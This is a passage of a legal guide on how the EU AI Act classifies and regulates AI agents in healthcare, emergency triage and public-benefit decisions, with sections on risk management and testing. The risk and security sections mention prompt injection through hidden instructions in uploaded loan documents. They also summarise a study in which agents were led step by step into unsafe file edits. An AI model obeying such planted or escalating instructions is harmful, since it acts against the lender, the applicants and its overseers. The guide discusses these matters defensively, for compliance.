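Whether software is a medical device depends on its purpose, not on the harm it could cause. MDCG counts staff planning as a non-medical purpose, so an agent that schedules nurses for an intensive care unit is not a medical device, even though its mistakes could leave the unit understaffed and kill someone.

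### How the risk class leads to the high-risk category

Device law sorts products into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Rule 11, which the website Lexaris reproduces, puts software in class IIa if it provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could seriously worsen someone's health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

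A notified body must assess devices in class IIa and above, so AI systems in those classes are high-risk. Most class I software needs no such assessment and is therefore not high-risk. MDCG (2025), a set of answers endorsed jointly with the EU's AI Board, adds that being high-risk under the AI Act does not move a device into a higher class. Few diagnostic agents can stay in class I, because their purpose is to inform diagnostic decisions.

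The same document lists devices that hospitals make for their own use as not high-risk under Article 6(1), because no notified body checks them. A hospital that builds an agent to read its own patients' scans could therefore avoid the high-risk rules that would apply to a company selling the same agent. Device law limits this freedom, for instance by ruling out industrial-scale production. Even so, the patient faces the same risk in both cases, and a hospital will often have less experience testing software than a specialist vendor.

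### Safety components

The Commission's draft chapter on regulated products mentions medical devices but gives no worked medical examples. Until more specific guidance appears, classifying medical devices means applying the method the chapter uses for lifts, gas appliances and machinery.

A diagnostic agent sold as a separate product is itself the device, so it doesn't matter whether it is a safety component. The question matters for AI inside a larger device, such as an infusion pump. According to the European Commission, such AI is a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, as with a function that stops the pump before an overdose. It also qualifies if its failure could endanger people or property, whatever the provider intended.

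The draft illustrates the second possibility with AI that makes a gas boiler more efficient. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the AI is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. By the same reasoning, AI that adjusts a pump's flow to save battery power is a safety component if an error could give the patient too much morphine. AI that only adjusts the brightness of the pump's screen is usually not one, but it could be if a failure left a nurse unable to read the dose. Harm to health includes serious psychological trauma, but not financial loss or inconvenience.

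The AI Omnibus, which the EU adopted after the draft was published, wrote much of this into the Act. The EU was concerned that the old definition covered more systems than the risks justified. Under the new Article 6(1a), AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, automation, user assistance or quality control is not a safety component. Article 6(1b) overrides this where a failure *would* endanger health and safety. The draft refers to failures that *could* do so, which seems a lower threshold, although the draft also excludes purely theoretical dangers. The final guidelines should adopt the Act's wording.

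### What the Omnibus changed for medical devices

Annex I has two sections. Products in Section A must meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements directly, while for products in Section B those requirements take effect only through the products' own laws. The European Union moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices in Section A. For device manufacturers, it made these main changes:

- By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt rules specifying where device law already gives equal or better protection. In those areas it may limit particular AI Act duties, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall.
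- The manufacturer follows the conformity assessment in device law, which will also cover the AI Act's requirements. This applies even if the device has a use listed in Annex III.
- Notified bodies for medical devices may assess AI under certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.
- Manufacturers may test high-risk AI devices in real-world conditions outside official test programmes, subject to the Act's safeguards and device law.

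The decision to keep devices in Section A was contested. According to the trade publication Medical Device Network, Parliament had voted by a large majority on 26 March 2026 to move them to Section B. MedTech Europe, an industry association that had argued for a single route through device law, regretted the final deal in *AI Act deal lands* (2026). Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposed the move, warning that devices in Section B would keep the high-risk label without meaningful high-risk duties. The organization did not think that copying the Act's requirements into device law would close this gap.

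The machinery rules suggest that this concern is partly justified. The Commission must add AI requirements to machinery law, but the list of requirements it has to reflect covers the system and its manufacturer and omits Article 26, which requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee a system. If medical devices followed the same model, a hospital might no longer have a duty under the AI Act to oversee a diagnostic agent, even if the manufacturer still had to design the agent for oversight.

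Medical devices could still move to Section B. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate Commission proposal of 16 December 2025 that would reform device law and make this change. The European Parliament's public health committee largely kept the original proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, warned in September that the reform could take devices out of the AI Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). Its members earn money from outside assessments, but the warning fits the text of the proposal.

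According to Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the reform would relax the classification rules for certain devices. This could also shrink the high-risk category, because any AI device that dropped from class IIa to ordinary class I would no longer need a notified body and so would stop being high-risk under Article 6(1), even if devices remained in Section A.

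### Why the exemption for minor tasks does not apply

The exception in Article 6(3) applies only to Annex III systems. The manufacturer of a class IIa diagnostic agent therefore cannot avoid the high-risk rules by arguing that the agent merely prepares the doctor's decision. Rule 11 was written for such agents, since it covers information that somebody else uses to decide.

The omission makes sense because device law has its own filters. Software that only files documents has no medical purpose, and low-risk devices stay in class I. A manufacturer can dispute the medical purpose, the class or, for embedded AI, whether the system is a safety component. If any of these challenges succeeds, the manufacturer does not have to register an exemption in the EU database, unless the system also has a use listed in Annex III.

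### Emergency calls, dispatch and triage

Point 5(d) of Annex III covers AI that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, sends out emergency services or decides which incident they attend first. It also covers emergency patient triage, which means deciding who needs care most urgently. The Commission's examples show that this part of the point means systems that prioritise patients, although its clumsy wording literally refers to the "dispatching" of triage systems.

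Emergency calls include text messages and video. An agent that listens to a call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a heart attack is high-risk, even though the call-taker decides what to do. The draft places a transcription tool outside point 5(d), even though the tool also picks out relevant keywords. The difference is whether the tool assesses how serious the emergency is. A provider would have trouble claiming that its tool only transcribes if the tool displays "not breathing" in red above the rest of the transcript.

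The Article 6(3) exemption is available here because point 5(d) is in Annex III. The Commission would exempt a tool that shows the commander at an accident the casualties' locations and body temperatures. But a tool that listed the coldest casualties first would be setting priorities.

A triage system can also be a medical device. If it meets the conditions of Article 6(1), it is high-risk and must be assessed by a notified body. If it does not, for example because a hospital made it for its own use, point 5(d) of Annex III still applies. The gap in high-risk coverage for in-house systems is therefore smaller for triage than for diagnosis.

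It is less clear whether a system that meets both sets of conditions must comply from December 2027, like other Annex III systems, or from August 2028, like other regulated products. Bird & Bird's *Navigating the interplay of MDR and AIA* reads the 2025 guidance as giving Annex I priority, but in the context of conformity assessment rather than compliance dates. The Omnibus likewise specifies which assessment to follow but not which date applies. A cautious provider would prepare for December 2027.

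### Five healthcare agents

| Agent | Classification | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic assistant that suggests diseases from symptoms and test results | High-risk under Article 6(1), at least class IIa | A hospital making it for its own use under device law |
| Emergency-room prioritiser | High-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a device that needs a notified body; otherwise under point 5(d) | Removing the prioritisation |
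| Mental health crisis chatbot that sorts contacts with an emergency service by urgency | High-risk under point 5(d) | Diagnosing users, which would probably bring it under Article 6(1) |
| Note-taking assistant that transcribes and formats a consultation | Not high-risk | Suggesting a diagnosis or treatment |
| Appointment scheduler that offers free times | Not high-risk | Ranking patients by medical urgency |

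The two routes are hard to separate when a system prioritises emergency-room patients. The draft's example under point 5(d) is a system that does this without performing a clinical assessment. An agent that orders patients by the category a nurse gave them and their waiting time could fit that description. But if the agent works out the category from blood pressure and chest pain, it is assessing patients clinically, and its provider should expect device law to apply.

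The Commission similarly describes the crisis chatbot as judging how severe and urgent a message is, without diagnosing anyone, and directing the response of an emergency mental health service. A chatbot that offers breathing exercises to people with exam nerves has no such role, so it falls outside point 5(d). It might still be a medical device if its maker advertises it as a treatment for anxiety disorders.

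The note-taking assistant can cause serious harm while staying outside both routes to high-risk classification. If it records "chest pain" as "no chest pain", a later doctor may miss a heart attack. But transcription has no medical purpose of its own, however severe the error. This changes if the vendor adds a panel that proposes a diagnosis or warns about drug interactions, because the software then analyses the patient's data for a medical purpose.

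Schedulers are easier to classify, because the draft expressly excludes appointment booking from point 5(d), along with estimates of healing time used to manage hospital beds. A scheduler that reads patients' symptoms and gives suspected cancer cases earlier appointments does more than book appointments, and may be a medical device. If it decides who is entitled to publicly funded care, point 5(a) applies instead.

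### General-purpose assistants that doctors use for diagnosis

A doctor might enter a patient's symptoms into a general office assistant whose terms of service forbid medical use, and then follow its suggestion. If the vendor's statements are consistent with that ban, the assistant is probably not a medical device, even if many doctors use it as one. Device law, like the AI Act, goes by the maker's stated purpose, so marketing that shows medical use would undermine the disclaimer.

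The European Commission's broad reading of general-purpose systems does not close this gap under Article 6(1), which the Commission says does not extend product laws to products they do not already cover. Under paragraph 12 of the draft, a vendor that sets no consistent limits could become responsible for emergency triage, which Annex III lists, but not for diagnosis, which it does not mention.

The hospital's position is also uncertain. If it connects the assistant to patient records and instructs it to suggest diagnoses, it has given the software a medical purpose. Normally, a deployer that makes a system high-risk in this way takes on the provider's duties. But if the resulting system counts as a device for the hospital's own use, it falls outside Article 6(1) under MDCG's answers, and nobody would have high-risk duties for an agent that suggests diagnoses.

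A vendor that wanted to certify a general assistant for diagnosis would need clinical evidence for each medical claim and test data that represent the device's intended patients. An assistant that answers questions about everything from rashes to chemotherapy has no single group of patients, and its most dangerous advice would probably put it in class III. The vendor might also need a new assessment whenever it replaced the underlying model.

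Certifying part of the product is more realistic. According to Sobande (2025), the June 2025 revision of the software guidance stresses that each module needs a clearly defined purpose. A vendor could certify a module that reads chest X-rays and block the rest of the assistant from interpreting scans.

European guidance from 2025 and 2026 still uses the test of stated purpose. The revised software guidance expressly includes AI but, as Sobande notes, makes no substantive changes. Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency, says deciding whether software is a medical device almost always requires a case-by-case assessment, which it leaves to the manufacturer. The Commission's 2026 draft on regulated products gives no example of a general-purpose assistant.

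Leaving the assessment to the manufacturer works poorly when the manufacturer benefits from medical use that it officially forbids. Some evidence of its real intentions may be public. For example, if it advertises its assistant's scores on medical exams, a regulator could treat the advertisement as promotional material for a medical purpose. That argument is stronger if the advertisement addresses doctors, and weaker if the exam is one of twenty tests in a technical report.

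## Eligibility for public benefits and services

Point 5(a) of Annex III covers AI systems intended for public authorities, or for others acting on their behalf, to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare. For example, it covers an AI agent that helps a public office decide whether the state will pay for a patient's care. It also covers systems that grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim such benefits.

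An agent that only assesses eligibility is high-risk even if officials make every payment decision, and so is one that only reclaims overpayments. Point 5(a) doesn't mention refusals, but the Commission includes them because recital 58 does. The omission hardly matters because an agent that refuses a claim has nearly always evaluated it first.

### Which bodies and which benefits

The Act doesn't define "public authority". The Commission uses a definition from EU case law, which covers the administration at every level as well as bodies that perform public services with special legal powers. A private company acts on an authority's behalf if the authority delegates a task to it or asks for its support in specific cases. If a city pays a company to assess who needs home care, an AI agent the company uses for those assessments falls under point 5(a).

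Point 5(a) does not cover a private body that acts on its own behalf, even when it is meeting a legal obligation. In a country where employers must pay the first weeks of sick pay, point 5(a) therefore probably does not cover an employer's AI agent that checks entitlement, although the employment rules may. When the social insurance office takes over the payments, point 5(a) covers the office's agent.

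Essential benefits include unemployment, sickness, family and housing benefits, pensions and minimum income. Essential services include long-term care, social housing, childcare and job training. The Commission excludes tax remission because it is not a benefit or service as such. This follows the wording, but it makes protection depend on whether a country supports people through benefits or tax relief, even though wrongly losing the same amount of either leaves a family equally worse off.

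### How far "evaluate" reaches

Evaluating eligibility includes working out how much someone should receive, as well as whether they qualify. It also includes making a recommendation to a case handler or producing a priority list, such as one that ranks applicants for social housing by income, household size and urgency, or one that divides a limited number of home-care hours among people who are all entitled to some.

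The Commission even includes an agent that assesses applications for income support and decides which the office should process first. Every claimant may eventually get the money, but one who waits three months can fall behind on rent.

| What the agent does | Classification |
|---|---|
| Tells the office which department should handle a claim | Outside point 5(a) |
| Assesses which healthcare applications need an in-depth outside examination | High-risk |
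| Identifies people who may need preventive care | Outside, if the result does not affect who gets it |
| Checks who is eligible for cancer screening and invites them | High-risk |
| Assesses companies' claims for reimbursement | Outside, because it evaluates no natural person |
| Translates a claim written in a foreign language | Exempt under Article 6(3) |

An office should be careful with the first row. If the agent sends straightforward claims to a fast team and doubtful ones to a slow team, it has evaluated the claims to sort them.

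Agents that only approve claims are high-risk too. If an approval is wrong, the office may later reclaim money that the claimant has already spent.

### Why a fraud flag counts

The Commission gives the example of a system that checks sickness benefit applications for irregularities or signs of fraud. A case handler then decides whether each flagged claim is fraudulent. The system is still high-risk because the flag determines whose application faces extra scrutiny, delay or suspension.

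A bank's fraud detector would not be high-risk because point 5(b) expressly excludes systems used to detect financial fraud, but point 5(a) has no such exception. Recital 58 cannot easily support an exception that lawmakers left out of point 5(a), because its passage on fraud detection concerns fraud in the offering of financial services. A benefits office might still cite the Commission's discussion of insurance, which interprets the recital to mean that fraud detection is generally not high-risk.

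A further, practical reason to treat benefits more strictly is that a claimant has only one office to apply to and may have no other income, whereas a customer wrongly suspected by one bank can try another.

Some checks, such as spotting duplicate forms, can remain exempt. But an agent is high-risk if it uses demographic, behavioural and financial data to predict who will commit fraud or depend on benefits for years, unless this amounts to social scoring, which is banned.

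### Facts, summaries and legal answers

The Commission considers a chatbot for case handlers high-risk if it answers legal questions about a particular person's claim, because the answers materially influence the handler's decision. A chatbot that supplies existing facts, such as the claimant's age, can be exempt as long as the handler reviews them. An agent that summarises medical reports can also be exempt, as long as the handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

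Factual questions can be harder to separate from legal ones than this suggests. A claimant's age is recorded in a database, but whether the claimant has lived in the country for five years may depend on a rule about whether eight months abroad interrupt the period.

Suppose someone claims invalidity benefit and submits 140 pages of medical reports. The office's agent condenses them to one page, looks up facts on request and assesses for the handler whether the claim meets the legal test. This assessment makes the whole agent high-risk. The summaries lose the exemption they would otherwise have because the assessment relies on them, so the provider must test them too.

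The distinction matters if the office switches off the legal answers and claims that the rest is exempt. The agent still selects which findings to include in the summary. If it omits a neurologist's remark that the claimant cannot sit for more than 20 minutes, the handler may conclude that the claimant can do office work, even though every sentence in the summary is true. Selecting findings requires some assessment of which ones matter for the benefit, which is close to applying the legal test. The Commission denies the exemption for narrow procedural tasks to systems that label documents "less useful", and omitting a finding can have a greater effect than labelling it less useful.

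The exemption for summaries therefore depends on the handler reading the reports. At two minutes a page, 140 pages take more than four and a half hours, and an office that buys a summariser probably wants to save that time. The Commission's example of an agent that summarises a conversation between a handler and an applicant is more convincing, because the handler took part in the conversation and can notice if something is missing.

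A better test would be how much freedom the agent has to choose what to include. An agent that copies every diagnosis and stated limitation into fixed fields, with page references, has a good case for the exemption, but the case is poor if the agent decides for itself what is relevant. A provider could check whether the summaries influence outcomes by giving the same files to two groups of handlers, one with the summaries and one without, and seeing whether their decisions differ noticeably. The European Commission does not treat its examples as exhaustive, so the final guidelines could add one about an agent that both summarises and selects.

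### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authorities, which also pay childcare benefit, adopted a risk classification model in 2013 to find inaccurate applications and renewals. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model used several dozen risk factors and gave an application points for each one it met. One factor was Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher scores. The model was partly self-learning, so it could change how it worked without new instructions from a programmer.

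The authorities automatically approved applications with low scores. They suspended payment for those with high scores, and an official then investigated the family. The state paid the benefit in advance and covered up to 96% of childcare costs for the poorest families, so having to repay it could be ruinous. The authorities could reclaim everything a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a late personal contribution. If they had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, they assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent could no longer repay in instalments. Some families lost their homes. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

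The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report on compensation, gives the most precise count of victims. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied and the state had recognised 43,753 of them as wronged. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400, for a total of almost €1.8 billion. These figures cover the whole affair, not just the families the model selected, but they leave out the parents' children, who also suffered.

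The number of recognised parents is disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. State secretary Sandra Palmen rejected this in the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament. The records behind the claim show that the authorities sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parents replied. Palmen also refused to repeat the assessments, the only way to settle the matter. If 20,000 parents were excluded, almost 24,000 recognised parents would remain.

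Redress is slow. By June 2026, more than 20,000 parents had asked for compensation for further losses. The Dutch government wants to offer a settlement to everyone entitled to one by the end of 2027, but it is at risk of missing that goal, according to its *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026).

### What the officials missed

Officials reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand, but they could not see what information had produced a score. They therefore could not notice that citizenship had contributed to it, or tell parents why the office had picked their family. Parents who asked what was wrong with their application often got no answer.

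The review was also poor in ways unrelated to software. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's current criteria for biased treatment include stopping the benefit without an individual assessment, failing to ask for missing information, and refusing or cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity. Officials were also under pressure to find money. Amnesty International reports that the tax authorities had to recover enough from alleged fraudsters to pay for the new detection methods.

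The authorities checked only families with high scores, so they could find mistakes only among those families. This can make a model look more accurate than it is. To learn whether the scores predicted mistakes, they would also have had to check a random sample of low-scoring applications.

### What the Act would have required

The Dutch tax authorities' model would have been high-risk under point 5(a), since a public authority used it to choose which applications for an essential benefit to investigate. The tax authorities called it a check for "inaccuracy" rather than fraud, but that would not have changed its classification. If they built it themselves, they would have had the duties of both provider and deployer. These include examining the data for bias, documenting and testing the model, keeping logs, registering the system and enabling officials to interpret and override its output.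 A public body must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before it uses such a system. Amnesty found that the Dutch authorities never assessed the human rights risks in advance.

Even a basic bias test should have found the problem, because citizenship was an explicit input rather than a pattern hidden in other data. But someone would also have had to consider it a problem. Most Annex III providers assess their own systems, so the authority that chose citizenship as a risk factor would also have judged whether the model was acceptable. An outside body would have reviewed the model only if the market surveillance authority had become suspicious.

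Existing law already prohibited part of what happened. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for processing applicants' dual nationality, which it called discriminatory, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. Enforcement Tracker, a database of data protection fines, says the administration should have deleted the data by January 2014 and did not need them for its risk system. The AI Act's duties would have applied before the system went into use, whereas the fine came after the families had lost their money.

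The Act would not have changed the harsh recovery rules. A fixed rule that treats every debt above €3,000 as a sign of bad faith is almost certainly not an AI system. The Act also does not stop a legislature from making families repay a whole year's benefit over one missing signature. Amnesty describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal. Better testing might have helped the authorities choose families more fairly without changing how badly they treated them.

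### Foreign ties as a risk factor in Denmark

Denmark has faced similar criticism more recently. Its benefits agency, UDK, and the pension institution ATP use a model called Model Abroad to identify groups of benefit recipients with "medium and high-strength ties" to countries outside the European Economic Area and prioritize them for fraud investigations. Amnesty International argues that this discriminates by national origin and migration status. Fortune's *Denmark’s renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024) covered the findings, and Amnesty International (2026) mentioned the Danish investigations again in a wider report on risk profiling.

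UDK replied that using citizenship in its algorithms does not amount to processing sensitive personal data, which Amnesty disputes. This matters under data protection law but not for point 5(a), which depends on a system's purpose. If Model Abroad is an AI system, it is high-risk on the Commission's reading, because it selects benefit recipients for investigation. It also evaluates them, so it could not use the exemption for minor tasks. However, it may not have to comply until August 2030, because a public authority is already using it. Even if it met every requirement of the AI Act, it could still breach anti-discrimination law.

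## Risk management, testing and records

The provider of a high-risk agent must identify how the agent could harm people, reduce those risks, test the result and keep records that an authority can check. Most of this work comes before release, but some continues for as long as the agent is in use. The duties are the same as for a simple scoring program, but they take more effort for an agent because it can use tools, remember earlier cases, read text written by strangers and pass work to other agents.

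### The risk cycle

Under Article 9, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. After release, it must repeat the process using what it has learned. The provider must remove or reduce risks through the agent's design where feasible, and control those it can't eliminate. Any remaining risk must be acceptable.

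The Act sets no figure for acceptable risk. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) found no specific method for calculating it in the Commission's impact assessment or guidelines. The paper warns of "risk hacking" if providers can choose their own method. For example, if a lender multiplies probability by severity and counts losing a home as 1,000 times as bad as a week's delay, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a home equals a 1 in 10 chance of the delay. A slightly lower weight would make losing the home rank as the smaller risk. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, which should make such choices harder to hide.

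For an agent, the provider should start with a list of what it can do. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, call for an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The inventory for the car-loan agent would include several sources of risk:

- With permission to make payments, the agent can turn a misread payslip into a loan that the customer cannot repay.
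- If its memory carries over between cases, one customer's details may affect another's result.
- An uploaded document may contain hidden instructions to approve the loan.
- A separate fraud agent may send it a false warning.

### Twenty steps at 99%

Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has set in advance. Thresholds for single steps can be misleading for an agent. Suppose a loan application takes 20 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the steps are independent. The probability that all of them succeed is:

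0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

About 18 in 100 applications will therefore contain at least one error. For 95% of applications to be error-free, each step would have to succeed about 99.74% of the time.

Steps in an application are rarely independent. A blurred scan may cause errors in five steps of the same application, so errors affect fewer applications than they would if the steps were independent, and more than 82% of applications are error-free. Some errors also don't change the decision. The provider should therefore test complete applications rather than multiply the results for single steps. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of applications are error-free, it needs 299 representative test applications with no failures, and more if any fail.

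An agent that misses the threshold may need fewer steps or more checks. If a check catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, the success rate of each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and about 98% of applications are processed without an error.

### Data quality and unequal errors

Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must examine the data for biases that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against those biases. If development involves no model training, these rules apply only to the testing data. It is unclear whether this exception covers a company that builds an agent on someone else's trained model. Such a company can rarely inspect the original training data, so its own tests matter most.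 These tests should include the documents, search results and stored memories that the agent will use.

An average can hide a serious problem. Suppose the lending agent wrongly refuses 400 of 10,000 applicants, or 4%. A group of 1,000 applicants accounts for 90 of those refusals:

- In the group, 90 / 1,000 = 9%.
- Among everyone else, 310 / 9,000 ≈ 3.4%.

The agent would pass a test that allows 5% wrongful refusals overall, even though it wrongly refuses people in the group 2.6 times as often as everyone else. At everyone else's rate, the group would have had about 34 wrongful refusals instead of 90. These numbers are too large for chance to plausibly explain the difference.

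The provider should also check how many people in each group qualified for a loan, since only they can be wrongly refused. If 500 of the 1,000 qualified, the agent wrongly refused 18% of them. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so to find these mistakes, loan officers could reassess a random sample of refusals without seeing the agent's result.

The provider may also need to know who belongs to which group. Data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, health, religion and some other characteristics, though not to data on age or sex. To address this, the European Union added Article 4a through the AI Omnibus, replacing a rule for providers of high-risk systems. Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other systems, may now also use such data to detect and correct bias, but the article does not require them to.

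This processing is allowed only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate for the purpose. The user may not give anyone else access to the personal data, and must delete them after correcting the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The Commission had proposed that the processing need only be "necessary". Parliament and the Council raised this to "strictly necessary", according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Providers can already use the new rule to prepare for December 2027.

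### The two results in the risk file

The provider records both results in its risk management file. The Act sets no thresholds for either problem, so the ones below are examples, and the provider would have to justify them.

| | Errors across many steps | Unequal refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | Wrongful refusals, or loans that customers can't repay | People in one group lose access to credit |
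| Threshold set before the test | At least 95% of applications free of errors | No group's rate above 1.25 times the rate for everyone else |
| Result | 82% | 9% against 3.4%, or 2.6 times |
| Decision | Do not release | Do not release |
| Measure | Compare the extracted income with bank statements; remove unnecessary steps | Find the documents or factors behind the refusals, correct the agent and test again |
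| Check after release | Review a weekly sample of complete applications | Compare groups every month |

The provider should fix the thresholds before it sees the results. Otherwise it could simply decide afterwards that 82% was good enough.

### Accuracy and security in agents

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that accuracy, consistency and robustness are poor measures of how well an agent does its job, although robustness comes closest. One of its examples is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. An improved version did much better in the company's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. A good test result in one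 workplace may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will perform in another.

Agents can also go wrong gradually. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *AI Agents Under EU Law*, tested nine models on simulated office work. A user first asked for harmless changes to files and later asked for a dangerous one. An agent failed only if it left a file in an unsafe state, whatever it wrote in its reply. This happened in 44.4% of 1,403 scored results. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest failure rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, at 92.9%.

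These figures measure how agents respond to a deliberate series of requests, and they don't predict how often agents fail in ordinary work. The panel also included small, cheap models, so stronger ones may do better. Long sequences of requests are still worth testing, because an agent that refuses a dangerous instruction at the start may accept it after ten routine edits.

The software around the model also affects how often it fails. When Bisconti and colleagues ran GPT-5.3 in one configuration of the coding tool Codex, its failure rate fell to 3.8%, but it also did less of the harmless work. A provider therefore has to test the model together with the tools, permissions and files it will have in use. The provider also has to measure useful work as well as safety, because an agent that does nothing would pass a test that only counted unsafe changes.

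Article 15 also requires protection against attackers who try to alter a system's behaviour, such as by manipulating its inputs. Nannini and colleagues stress that limits on an agent's privileges should be enforced outside the language model. If the bank's policy caps car loans at €20,000, the payment system should block anything larger. An instruction in the agent's prompt is much weaker protection, because a forged document might cause the agent to ignore it.

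### Documentation and logs

Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, including the system's design, data, tests and risk management. For an agent, the provider should also record the exact model version, the prompts, every tool and permission, what the memory retains and which other agents can send it instructions. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up.

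Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act doesn't prescribe a log format for agents, but a log of final decisions would rarely be enough. If the lending agent misreads a payslip, for example, its refusal may still look reasonable. The provider needs a trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's inputs, tool calls, intermediate results and actions in one case. The trace should also identify the model version and any stored memory the agent used. The same records can help explain a decision to the applicant.

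### Quality management and the conformity assessment

The provider also needs a quality management system under Article 17, with written policies and procedures for matters such as testing, data, product changes and incident reports. The system must also set out who is responsible for them. For an agent, the procedures should cover who may add a tool, widen a permission or approve a new model. The Omnibus lets smaller companies scale the system to their size if it stays rigorous enough to comply.

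Before release, the provider carries out a conformity assessment under Article 43. For most Annex III uses, it checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and design. Biometrics is currently the only Annex III area in which outside bodies assess systems, according to the recitals of the EU's Omnibus. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the system. No outside body has to approve the thresholds in the risk file before release, even if a lender's threshold permits 20% wrongful refusals.

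### The state of the technical standards

Harmonised standards should reduce this freedom. The quality management standard, EN 18286, is the first to support the AI Act, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. In its request for standards, the European Commission says that the presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements a standard covers. Following EN 18286 therefore does not show that an agent is accurate or fair.

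The table combines the subjects that Nannini and colleagues list with the status that Danish Standards reported in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (July 2026).

| Subject | Articles | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | 17 | Harmonised since October 2026 |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | 9 | Consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Data quality (prEN 18284) and bias (prEN 18283) | 10 | Consultation expected in September 2026 |
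| Logging, transparency and oversight (prEN 18229-1) | 12–14 | Consultation until 20 August 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) | 15 | Working draft in January 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | 15 | Consultation until 30 July 2026 |

The standards bodies were aiming to finish the standards by the end of 2026. The drafts take some account of agents. For example, the one on risk management requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is. But Nannini and colleagues cite a report in which the think tank The Future Society concluded that the standards would probably not fully cover the risks from agents.

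The process for writing the standards is also controversial. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's involvement could weaken the limits on agents. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### When a change requires a new assessment

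Companies often update agents, and Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

A new tool can easily cross this line. Replacing one currency converter with another should change little. But giving an agent that only recommends loans the power to pay them out creates new risks, and the provider should expect to do a new assessment unless the original tests covered them.

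A new model version may invalidate the old test results even though the purpose stays the same. The provider could plan for this by specifying in the initial assessment which tests a replacement model must pass and at what thresholds. A general statement that the model "may change" should not be enough, because it would let the provider exempt almost any update.

Behaviour that an agent learns in use is the hardest to judge. An agent that remembers how loan officers correct it might gradually start to refuse more self-employed applicants. It may then no longer meet the requirements it met at launch, even though nobody has released an update.

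*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a similar problem in hospital triage. After a disease outbreak, a provider retrains its system every night for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how the system explains its results. The hospital's engineers also make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree.

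Under Ferrario's test, a system remains the same system if it keeps the same function, the same commitments, such as fairness and explainability, and the same level of performance against them. The triage system fails this test unless its provider planned for the changes. The test is a useful reminder that stable accuracy doesn't prove that a system still complies. Taken literally, however, it would also treat an improved system as a new one, whereas the Act's criterion is whether the change affects compliance or the intended purpose.

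### Can an agent that drifts comply?

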